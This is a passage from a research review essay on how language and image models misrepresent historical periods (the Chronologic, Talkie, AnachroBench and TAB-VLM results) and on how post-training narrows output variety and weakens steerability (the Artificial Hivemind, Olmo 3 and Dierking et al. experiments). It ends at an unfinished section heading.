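In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year and asked it to continue in the same style. Given a passage about using cold light in instantaneous photography, GPT-4o wrote that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images" and went on to wildlife and candid photography. Given the same passage, GPT-1914, a small model they had trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, wrote about paper coated with collodion, gelatine plates and exposures of no more than a second. GPT-1914 is less coherent than GPT-4o, but it named photographic materials of the period.

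To measure the difference, they trained another model to estimate when a passage was published. They then compared the estimated dates of the real passages, P, with those of a model's continuations, Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here M is the average of the two distributions. The result is 0 when P and Q are identical.

| Source of the continuations | Divergence from real passages |
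|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given one example | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o, given 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-1914 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on period prose | 0.002 |

The estimated dates of GPT-4o's passages peaked in the twenty-first century, and giving it twenty examples worked no better than giving it one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 pairs of passages and continuations removed nearly all of the difference. Two thousand pairs are probably too few to teach a model the style of a whole decade, so GPT-4o-mini must have already learned much of it.

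However, models can imitate the style of 1914 more easily than the beliefs of the time. For a harder test, the researchers chose 250 passages on topics that people understood differently then, such as beriberi, which writers often blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 200 of these at a time and asked it about the rest. Experts then saw four unlabeled answers to each question and picked the one they believed was real. They chose the real prose 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent, GPT-4o's 10 percent and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4 percent. If they had guessed at random, they would have chosen the real prose 25 percent of the time.

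Some of the untuned models' failures were easy to spot because the answers included a disclaimer such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that". This happened in up to 20 percent of answers, depending on the model. In these cases, the model used the date in the request but commented on it instead of writing from the perspective of that time.

### How Chronologic scores an answer

*Chronologic*, from September 2026, tests much newer models on a much wider range of requests. Underwood and colleagues wrote its 866 questions from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. They rejected well-known authors, whom models might quote, and sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from cities such as Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. To check for memorized text, they removed obscure names from 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in, but the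 models failed in all 240 attempts.

In 359 of the questions, the model fills a gap in a passage. In 273, it writes a short passage or a line of dialogue, and the other 234 test knowledge, inference and the ability to say that a question can't be answered. Each question has a *frame*, which names the context the answer should fit, such as a discussion of coastal forts by a US Army engineer in 1861. It also has three to seven *distractors*, which are wrong or weaker answers, some of them real passages from another time or point of view.

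For 520 of the simpler questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with the real one, without knowing which is which, and the answer passes if it is at least as good. The other 346 questions, including all the generation questions, allow partial credit. Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answers in pairs, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the wins and losses into a strength, θ, for each answer. This is the same formula that developers use to turn raters' choices into reward scores. The next step is to compare the model's answer with the real ones:

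Δθ = θ(model's answer) − average θ(real answers)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bΔθ)))

The researchers set *a* so that an answer exactly as strong as the real ones scores 0.90. They fitted *b* mainly to how much real answers to the same question differ, which suggests how much variation is acceptable.

The question about the Army engineer, for example, asks whether rifled guns are destined to replace the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns. GPT-4o's answer beat two real passages from the wrong context, one from 1873 that uses British terms and one from 1864 about siege warfare, but it lost to two distractors written by newer models and scored only 0.16. GPT-4o had written that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and the researchers suspect that this phrase hurt the answer. Nobody in 1861 could be sure that rifled guns would win. That uncertainty is the distinguishing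 detail in this case, and GPT-4o replaced it with hindsight.

Two smaller models judge style separately. One estimates an answer's date, and the other estimates whether a person or a language model wrote it. Each answer is ranked against real passages of similar length from within ten years of the requested date. If a model's style matched the period perfectly, its ranks would spread evenly from 0 to 1. The score is

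100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

where W measures how far the ranks are from an even spread and W₀ is how far real passages would be by chance. A score of 100 means the judge can't distinguish the model's answers from real prose.

### Better scores, and what the frame adds

The table shows some of the results. All the scores are out of 100.

| Model | Filling gaps | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
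|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, shuffled frames | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

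In two years, the generation score rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o to 71.7 for GPT-5.6, on a scale where real answers average 90. To see how the scores relate to readers' preferences, the researchers had six people judge 90 pairs of answers. The readers agreed with the scoring method 69 percent of the time and with one another 67 percent of the time. Each 10-point difference between two models added about 5 percentage points to the chance that a reader would prefer the higher-scoring one. At that rate, readers would prefer GPT-5.6 to GPT-4o about 73 percent of the time, a clear improvement, but smaller than you would expect from the scores.

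Generation scores have hardly moved since GPT-5.4. Differences of less than 11 points could be due to chance, so the results don't show that GPT-6 Astra is any better at this than GPT-5.4. The researchers didn't test any Claude models, because Claude models were the judges.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 received the right questions with the wrong frames. Its generation score fell by 13.7 points, from 68.0 to 54.3, while its scores for filling gaps and for knowledge fell by 6.2 and 7.2. So GPT-5.4 does adapt its answers to the requested context. Its generation score was still 54.3 presumably because many questions reveal much of the context by themselves. A question about 15-inch smooth-bore guns suggests a military writer of the 1860s even when the frame is wrong. The 13.7-point drop is therefore more informative about substitution than the total of 68.0, because a model can earn much of that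 total without following the specific part of the request.

### Models that reject their own answers

Underwood and colleagues also had each model choose between the real answer and its own answer when its own had scored below 0.5. The reasoning models chose the real answer 71 to 84 percent of the time.

This suggests the models had learned more about the period than they used. However, recognizing the right word is easier than producing it. Someone who has read a few old magazines might notice that "nainsook" belongs in one without being able to come up with the word. The models may also have recognized machine-written prose in general, which would require no knowledge of the period.

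Claude Opus 5's comments on the sleeve sentence are better evidence, because it supplied words it hadn't been shown. It said a real columnist would have named the sleeve, and gave "coat sleeve", "demi-long", "bishop" and "pagoda" as examples. It also dated another impostor to about 1825–1835, partly because other fabrics had replaced gros de Naples, a silk, by the 1870s. All four of its verdicts were correct. Opus 5 had clearly learned the kind of vocabulary the sleeve sentence lacks. But this was an informal trial, and a different model may have written the sentence.

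A more direct test would be to ask a model which fabrics, trimmings and sleeves American magazines described in 1871, check the list against real magazines, and then ask for an 1871 fashion column in a new conversation. If the list was right and the column was still vague, missing knowledge could not explain the vagueness.

Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on only 340 examples from books outside the benchmark raised its date fidelity from 65.8 to 98.9. As with GPT-4o-mini, so few examples could hardly have taught it a century of usage, so the training brought out a style the model had already learned. The training did not make the model's answers more accurate, as its knowledge score fell slightly and its score for filling gaps fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

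If models can detect what is wrong with their answers, they should be able to revise them. Underwood and colleagues think this reflection may produce the first plausible historical chatbots, and that reasoning may already explain much of the recent progress. That seems likely, though GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra reasoned at a high effort setting and still scored about 18 points below real answers.

### Caricature

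GPT-6 Astra's date fidelity is almost perfect, at 99.3, but its human authenticity is only 23.7. The two judges measure different things, so a text can sound exactly like it was written in 1884 and also sound like a language model. The researchers advise against giving the authenticity score much weight, since fine-tuning can easily raise it. GPT-4.1's score rose from 11.9 to 88.4 after fine-tuning on 340 examples.

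When the researchers read the answers, though, they found that the models tended toward *caricature*, exaggerating whatever differs most from present-day norms. Neither score directly measures this fault. Characters in the models' nineteenth-century novels said "thee" and "thou" where characters in real novels of the period would not have, and women became overly pious. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

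Ordinary substitution leaves out the distinguishing details, while caricature includes some but exaggerates them, usually the ones everybody already associates with the period. The result may still be a kind of typical neighbor, since the model has replaced one writer of 1876 with the popular idea of a Victorian.

A caricature of a Victorian doctor can leave out details that are very hard to notice. A medical textbook from 1888 says, "The real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke." In a current language model's version, the heart's contraction and relaxation are the "primary driver" of blood flow. All of its words existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960. The meaning is different too, because "the real cause" implies that there is only one.

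Some remedies for substitution, such as CoDA, amplify the effect of an unusual word in the prompt. They could help when "1870s" has too little influence on the output, but they would probably make the caricature worse if the model is already exaggerating the 1870s.

*TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes a related fault that critics of historical fiction call "costume drama", in which the style belongs to the period but the assumptions are modern. In the paper's example, GPT-5.1 describes an airplane as a vehicle that soars above the clouds, which is no use in a simulation of 1875, before airplanes existed.

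### Models trained only on old text

If modern text crowds out old text, a model that has never seen modern text should do better. *Introducing talkie* describes two models that allow an unusually clean test of this. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained Talkie-1930 on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, then trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation on text from the modern web.

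*Chronologic* has a second scoring method that suits such models because it doesn't require them to write anything. It measures the probability a model assigns to the real answer and to each distractor, and counts the question as correct if the real answer has the highest probability.

| Base model | Filling gaps (% correct) | Generation questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 39.5 | 24.9 |
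| Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 |

Training on old text roughly doubled the number of correct choices. Since the twin models differ only in their training data, this is strong evidence that skewed data creates a preference for the modern version before any post-training. Qwen 2.5 did worse than guessing, presumably because it assigned higher probability to modern-sounding wrong answers than to the correct ones.

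In writing, however, even the tuned version of Talkie, which did better than GPT-4o, got less than half of GPT-5.6's generation score. Talkie's date fidelity was 87.7, lower than that of several models trained mostly on modern text. Talkie is a fairly small model, and poor scanning of old pages makes its training text less useful. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on conventionally scanned text learned 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70 percent.

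Another reason is that old text has its own typical case. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tested Talkie before its release, describes it in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) as floating in time. When Breen asked 100 copies of the model what year it was, the median answer was around 1860. Asked who the current president was, one copy named Buchanan and predicted that Lincoln would succeed him. When Breen asked 70 copies about themselves, they overwhelmingly said they were male, surprisingly often said they lived in London, and gave occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. A model like this is unlikely to replace an American fashion writer of the 1870s with a modern blogger, but it could still substitute a London physician.

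Choosing a different cutoff date only partly solves this problem, because a cutoff keeps out later text but still lets in everything earlier. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, mentions Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Training on text from a single decade would be more precise, but there would be much less of it to learn from.

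Post-training can also reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues tuned Talkie on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used preference training with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. After preference training, an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this when tuning their model, TypewriterLM. They restrict each example answer to words from a source passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". They argue that deleting modern facts from the examples is not enough, because modern habits of language would remain.

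Even a model trained on no modern text may not give a faithful answer. Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained TimeCapsule only on texts from 1800 to 1875, and it described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". A real Victorian probably wouldn't have said that. Such answers may give historians an interesting way to explore the period's associations, as Grigorian and Yaghoobian intend, but would not help someone who wanted a particular writer's voice.

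### Pictures of the past

Image models have similar defaults. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images with FLUX.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL, an older Stable Diffusion model. Each prompt combined one of 100 activities with one of ten periods, as in "a person listening to music in the 18th century", and each model made ten images per prompt.

The prompts didn't specify a style, so a separate model classified the style of each image. The table shows the most common style and its share of the images. For the last column, the researchers changed the prompts to request photorealism and discourage black and white.

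| Period | FLUX.1 | Stable Diffusion 3 | SDXL | SDXL, photorealism requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | painting, 88% | painting, 86% | engraving, 93% | engraving, 83% |
| 19th century | painting, 58% | painting, 64% | engraving, 61% | engraving, 51% |
| 1910s | monochrome, 75% | monochrome, 82% | monochrome, 73% | painting, 78% |
| 1930s | monochrome, 77% | monochrome, 79% | monochrome, 73% | painting, 51% |
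| 21st century | photography, 84% | photography, 94% | illustration, 83% | illustration, 90% |

In most of these cases, the model is filling in a detail the user left open, not replacing one the user requested. A user who asks for the seventeenth century without specifying a style has little reason to object to an engraving, since pictures from the period look like that. In the last column, however, the user asked for something else, and 83 percent of SDXL's seventeenth-century images were still engravings. For the 1910s, SDXL stopped using black and white but mostly produced paintings. Similarly, when Kang and Zwicker steered Mochi away from one common scene, it produced another wrong one.

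The classifier may explain part of this result. It learned its categories from an art website and may misclassify glossy, realistic images as illustrations. That could be why requesting photorealism seemed to make SDXL's images of the present day *less* photographic.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also looked for anachronisms. A language model listed modern objects that might appear for each prompt, and three vision models voted on whether each object was in the image. This method found at least one anachronism in 20 percent of Stable Diffusion 3's nineteenth-century images and 25 percent of its images of the 1930s. Examples from the three image generators include headphones in the eighteenth century, a vacuum cleaner in the nineteenth and a laptop in the 1930s. The votes matched human judgments 75 percent of the time, so the rates are approximate.

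The headphones show how one part of a request can override another. "Listening to music" is strongly associated with headphones in modern pictures, and "in the 18th century" has too little influence to remove them. Missing knowledge probably isn't the main problem, because the model could leave out headphones without knowing what an 18th-century concert looked like.

The findings on gender and race are much weaker because they compare the images with GPT-4o's estimates of the demographics. FLUX.1 showed more men than estimated in cooking scenes, and more women than estimated in scenes of education in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. It and the other models also generally showed more white people than estimated, although the gap was smaller for the twenty-first century. The researchers could check the estimates against historical statistics for only three categories of activity, and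 had no such data for race. The prompts also named no country, and the plausible ancestry of a person farming in the seventeenth century depends on where the farm is. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić call the estimates a coarse approximation, and the estimates may contain the same stereotypes as the images.

All three models are old for late 2026, and there is less evidence on newer ones. *TempViz* (2026) includes human ratings of how well five models follow a stated time. *ToolArtist* (2026) gives a detailed example from a system that can use tools while making an image. The prompt describes a saltpeter miner in the Chilean port of Antofagasta in February 1891, watching the last shipment being loaded during a civil war. The system met 50 percent of the points on a checklist, while two competitors met 30 and 20 percent.

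The picture met the points on workers' clothing, colonial masonry, a steam freighter, desert and morning fog. The points it missed seem to have included the iron cranes, the steam locomotives, the burlap bags of saltpeter and the signs of British merchant banks. The picture could show almost any old desert port, and the missing details were largely the ones that made this one a saltpeter port financed from Britain. This is one example, chosen by the system's developers, but it suggests that newer systems still have the problem.

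Some benchmarks could even encourage caricature. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) tests whether an image reflects "the iconic elements of a specific historical period". Iconic elements are the ones most people associate with a period, so a caricature could score very well.

### Seeing what doesn't belong

Tests in which models only look at pictures make it easier to tell whether a model lacks knowledge or fails to use it. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) inserted modern objects into 1,600 photographs from 1870 to 1929. It asked models whether the object was in the picture, then whether the scene was consistent with its stated country and period. One model confirmed that a French scene contained a drone but still accepted the scene as consistent with 1870–1919.

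When GPT-4o had correctly noticed the object, it rejected the scene 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 91.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88.9 percent for people. Rejection rates varied widely by object, averaging 59.9 percent for helicopters but only 20.1 percent for traffic cones across 18 models. Many people would struggle to say when traffic cones came into use, so some of these errors probably reflect missing knowledge.

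The researchers then took 84 pairs of original and edited photographs that most of six selected models had got wrong, and added a note stating what the object was and when it was invented or became common. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10.7 to 92.9 percent. The note both supplied the date and drew attention to the object, and either could explain the improvement. The models' explanations suggest that attention mattered, since they mentioned the object in 165 of 175 correct answers but only 28 of 329 wrong ones. Park, Lim and colleagues say their test can't separate the two causes. A note that named the object without giving its date would help separate them.

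Results are also mixed for Indian artifacts. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (Ranjan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models on TAB-VLM, a benchmark of 600 multiple-choice questions about 1,600 objects, from prehistoric pottery to modern works. The best model, GPT-5.2, answered 58.7 percent correctly, compared with 12.8 percent for guessing.

| Task | GPT-5.2 (%) | Guessing (%) |
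|---|---|---|
| Pick out materials not yet available | 92.1 | 6.25 |
| Name the object's period | 65.0 | 25.0 |
| Find the object from a different period | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| Choose the available manufacturing techniques | 56.0 | 6.25 |
| Find three objects from the same period | 45.2 | 10.0 |
| Put four objects in order of age | 37.2 | 4.2 |

GPT-5.2 was best at the task that depends most on general historical facts and worst at one that depends on comparing objects by eye. Its mistakes also suggest that it relied on what old things typically look like. For example, it judged a well-preserved Bronze Age seal to be newer than a weathered sculpture from the much later Classical period. Models also often grouped objects by material, such as terracotta, when the question was about their period. GPT-5.2 evidently knows a lot about the history of materials, but it often fails to apply that knowledge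 to a particular object. Its answers to the manufacturing questions show that it also lacks some of the facts.

### Larger models and newer models

According to the overshadowing law, larger models should be more likely to give the common answer instead of the rare one. None of these tests measures the law's ratio, R, but most of their results suggest the opposite. In TAB-VLM, accuracy rose from 19.7 to 32.8 percent between the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, and from 30.5 to 36.2 percent between the 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3. Ranjan and colleagues argue that size alone won't solve the problem, which may be true, but size didn't make it worse in these models.

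*Chronologic* allows a comparison across a wider range of model sizes. When the models wrote freely, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 20.2 on generation and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 13.2, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers measured probabilities instead, the larger model chose the real answer for 8.8 percent of generation questions and the smaller one for 9.5 percent. Having ten times as many parameters barely changed how strongly the model preferred modern-sounding text. By contrast, fine-tuning the smaller model on 119 period books raised its accuracy at filling gaps from 8.6 to 36.2 percent.

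We can't tell whether model size explains the much larger improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes and the newer models also reason before they answer. Newer models aren't always more faithful, either. Stable Diffusion 3 came out after SDXL but put modern objects into images of the past more often.

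## Does post-training weaken explicit requests or only narrow open ones?

Post-training may be why a model that knows the word "nainsook" leaves it out of an 1870s fashion column. It could have made the model's answers more alike when the user leaves things open, or made the model worse at doing what the user specifies. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call the first effect *default collapse* and the second *steerability loss*. An assistant that always suggests meat dishes has a collapsed default, but a vegan can tolerate that if the suggestions change once the assistant knows about the diet. With steerability loss, the suggestions stay the same or change only after the user insists repeatedly.

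In theory, a model could have either problem without the other. The formula for the result of preference training applies to each request separately, so rewarding tropical beaches in response to "a beach" shouldn't affect the response to "a snowy beach". But a real model uses the same parameters for every request, so training on one can change the response to another. Much of the best-known evidence doesn't show how much this happens because it comes from open requests.

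### Time is a river

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots, and collected 50 responses per request from each model. To measure how similar the responses were, they used a model that turns texts into lists of numbers. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

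Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Their plot of responses from 25 models shows two groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this description. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the responses and the weaver in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. They conclude that the responses have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of others.

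Much of that tail comes from responses that offer a menu of metaphors, which mostly came from five of the models. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, 85.1 percent chose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate an effective number of metaphors,

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of metaphor i. Two equally common metaphors would give 2, and the committed responses gave 1.86. In 2,150 responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models, the river's share was 90.2 percent and weaving's was 3.3 percent. So the correction makes the models look more repetitive on this request, if anything. However, time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

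Their objection to the similarity scores is more serious. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone even when their ideas differ, so a similarity of 0.8 is less remarkable than it looks next to the 0.11 or so typical of responses to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that same-request pairs with different ideas, such as a river and a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs passed 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2 percent of all same-request pairs passed 0.8 in a test of a sampling method meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real, but much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the version Schaeffer and colleagues quote, and describes the unrelated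 pairs only as a reference for the scale.

Neither group compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but left out the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tried five rewordings of the request, such as asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés. All five made the responses more varied by most measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses that the labeling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance, and the share of responses that the model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Prompting can therefore make a model rely less on its default idea, though it's unclear how many new ideas result.

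Reward models may contribute to the narrowing. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 responses, and found that reward models agreed less with the average human rating when people considered the responses about equally good. Some of this drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when responses vary less in quality. But if a reward model gives equally good responses different scores, GX-Chen and colleagues' formula predicts that training will magnify the difference.

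### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Olmo 3 is a family of models whose training data and versions from each stage of training are public. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares 13 of the 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks, from summarizing to writing stories. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained after each stage.

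| Version | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After DPO (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | stage skipped | stage skipped | 93 |

Think, the reasoning version, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and changed little after that. Just two other models had written the roughly 2.3 million examples used in that stage. Instruct lost a good deal of variety in DPO as well. Its loss there fits the preference-training view better than the OLMo-2 story results did, since most of the change in those came before DPO. But models rather than people judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, so human taste for the familiar may not be the cause.

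Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct largely to their data, because Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. That seems plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned version of Think, whose variety had already fallen to 38 percent of the base model's, and variety then recovered to 62 percent. Broader data may explain the recovery, but so may retraining a collapsed model on almost any different data. Either way, it is encouraging that further training can restore some of the variety.

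They also tested whether writing out its reasoning narrowed Think's answers. When they made the model skip the reasoning, it got more problems wrong, but on nearly every task its answers were no more varied.

Some of the lost variety was worth losing, since a base model's answers to a programming problem differ partly because many of them are wrong. When only correct answers to one set of programming problems were compared, less than 10 percent of the narrowing remained. Wrong answers don't explain the narrowing in stories. The base model's 16 stories per prompt were as varied as about 6.9 completely different ones, while those of the finished Think and Instruct models were as varied as about 2.6. A model acting as judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97 percent of the time.

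The same study also tested explicit requests with IFEval, one of its 15 tasks, which gives models instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Think followed 79 percent of them, while RL-Zero, which had kept far more of the base model's variety, followed about 49 percent. Format rules differ greatly from dressmakers' vocabulary, but the result shows that a model can lose most of its variety and still follow explicit instructions well.

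### Learning from a description and examples

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, found that post-training hurt performance on a different kind of explicit request. They built more than 90 tasks in which a model has to adjust to information in the prompt that it couldn't have known beforehand. In many of them, the model receives one person's answers to survey questions and has to predict that person's next answer. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1.

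The instruction-tuned version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. On eight ordinary tests of ability, it did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. Instruction tuning had evidently made the models worse at learning something that went against their expectations, but not at learning from examples in general.

Most of the damage seems to be to the models' probabilities. Gemma's accuracy at predicting individual answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll, fell only from 42.1 to 40.4 percent after tuning. But its average loss, which is −log p for the person's real answer, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The typical probability it gave the real answer therefore fell from e^(−1.50), or 22 percent, to e^(−4.10), or under 2 percent. When the tuned model was wrong, it had nearly ruled out the real answer. Someone who wants one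 answer would hardly notice the change, but someone who takes many samples to find a rare answer would see it much less often.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create strong expectations that examples can't easily override, or that it involves too many tasks with a single right answer. As a remedy, they train a base model on a description of a task followed by many different valid outputs in random order. Because several outputs fit each description, the model does best by spreading its probability over all of them and adjusting as more outputs appear. On new tasks, the resulting models mostly matched the base models and sometimes did better.

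A person's survey answers imply what their next answer might be, much as "fashion writer in the 1870s" implies nainsook, so these tasks are more like the fashion request than the snowy beach request.

### Training a model toward one side

Comparing finished models can't show which part of post-training did the harm. Dierking and colleagues therefore ran the training themselves. They used 2,953 multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite values. One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible. The questions cover six dimensions from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's work on cultural values:

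- accepting or questioning authority
- the individual or the group
- structure or uncertainty
- achievement or care and quality of life
- long-term or short-term benefits
- indulgence or restraint

For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, for a total of twelve runs. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They then tested the models on questions left out of training, including every question about work and family.

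Each test question comes in three forms. The default form just asks the question. The steering form describes one side's values and tells the model to answer accordingly. The recognition form describes one side and asks which answer fits it. A question counts as steerable or recognized only if the model gets it right for both sides. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the twelve runs.

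| Stage | Picks the trained side by default (%) | Steerable (%) | Recognized (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 88 | 76 |
| After supervised fine-tuning toward one side | 100 | 0.9 | 11 |
| After short retraining on recognition | 90 | 95 | 94 |

After the one-sided training, Llama picked the trained side's answer almost every time, even when instructed to do the opposite. The training data contained only questions and preferred answers, so it included no examples of disobeying an instruction. Llama had generalized from "choose this side" to "choose this side whatever the user says". In the terms of the previous sections, this is closer to learning the wrong goal than to following a bad reward, because the reward didn't cover users who ask for the other side.

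In the DPO runs, the default could collapse while the model stayed steerable. GPT-4.1 mini picked the trained side by default almost every time at every setting. Its steerability stayed above 80 percent when the penalty for moving away from the reference model was strong (β = 2), but fell below 25 percent when the penalty was weak (β = 0.05). A developer who checks only the default would see about the same result from both settings.

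The RLHF runs are harder to interpret, though they do illustrate how training turns a majority into near-unanimity. With reward models trained on preferences split 75 to 25, the strongest setting produced a default of 93 percent for the majority's side, about the same as with unanimous preferences. But many of these models put little probability on either of the two permitted answers, so their multiple-choice scores are less reliable. When they answered in their own words, the models under the *weakest* pressure were the least steerable, which doesn't fit the idea that more pressure does more harm.

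### Can't or won't?

Dierking and colleagues distinguish "can't" failures of steering, in which the model doesn't recognize which answer fits the requested side, from "won't" failures, in which it recognizes the answer but doesn't give it. Most failures in their experiments were "can't" failures, since steerability and recognition tended to decline together.

To test the connection, they retrained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone. After a small number of updates, both scores rose from near zero to over 90 percent, and the models mostly kept their trained default. They point out that some of the increase may be due to the similar wording of the steering and recognition questions. The retraining also had side effects. Afterward, one of the twelve models gave valid written answers only 21 percent of the time.

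The trained Llama may still be able to tell which answer is which. Random guessing would get both sides right about a quarter of the time, but Llama did so only 11 percent of the time, so it presumably often picked the same answer for both sides. That could be a reflex rather than a gap in its knowledge, which would also explain why so little retraining fixed it. The recognition test is an imperfect measure of ability in any case. Before training, Llama was steerable on 88 percent of questions but recognized only 76 percent, so it was steerable on at least 12 percent of questions where it failed the recognition test.

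Written answers also suggest that the ability survived. Another model rated how well they followed an instruction to take the untrained side, on a scale from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. Llama's average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still above neutral. At one late point in training, it chose the trained option on nearly every multiple-choice question, but its written answers still leaned toward the requested side, with an average of 4.89. People mostly ask chatbots for text, so the written scores probably better reflect what users would see.

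A smaller experiment with political survey questions is an exception to this pattern. One-sided training reduced steerability from 46 to 31 percent, but recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent. Recognition and steerability are clearly related, but this result makes it hard to argue that losing one simply causes the loss of the other.

The failures on the altered puzzles in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* look more like "won't" than "can't", because the Qwen models usually recognized the unusual condition and then dropped it. Training a model to recognize what the user wants would probably do little if it already does.

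Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse. The developer chooses a target for how often each perspective should appear in answers to open questions, and training is then penalized for straying from it. In the ideal solution, the share of perspective s is

p*(s) ∝ p(s)^(1−α) × q(s)^α,

where p is the share that ordinary RLHF would produce, q is the target, and α sets how strongly the target counts, from 0 to 1. Suppose RLHF would give one side 99 percent of the answers and the target is an even split. With α at 0.5, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and the neglected side gets 9 percent of the answers instead of 1 percent. An early test moved the answers closer to the target, but the researchers haven't yet shown that the method preserves steerability.

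These experiments show that post-training can weaken explicit requests, but they don't measure how much it has done so in the assistants people use. Ordinary post-training includes many examples of users asking for different things and getting them, which the one-sided training lacked. The requests in the experiments were also unusually easy to understand. One sentence is enough to explain that someone values the group over the individual, and the model only had to choose between two given answers. A request for an 1870s column is harder because it doesn't explain what dressmakers called their fabrics, and the model has to produce the words itself.

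### Poems that rhymed anyway

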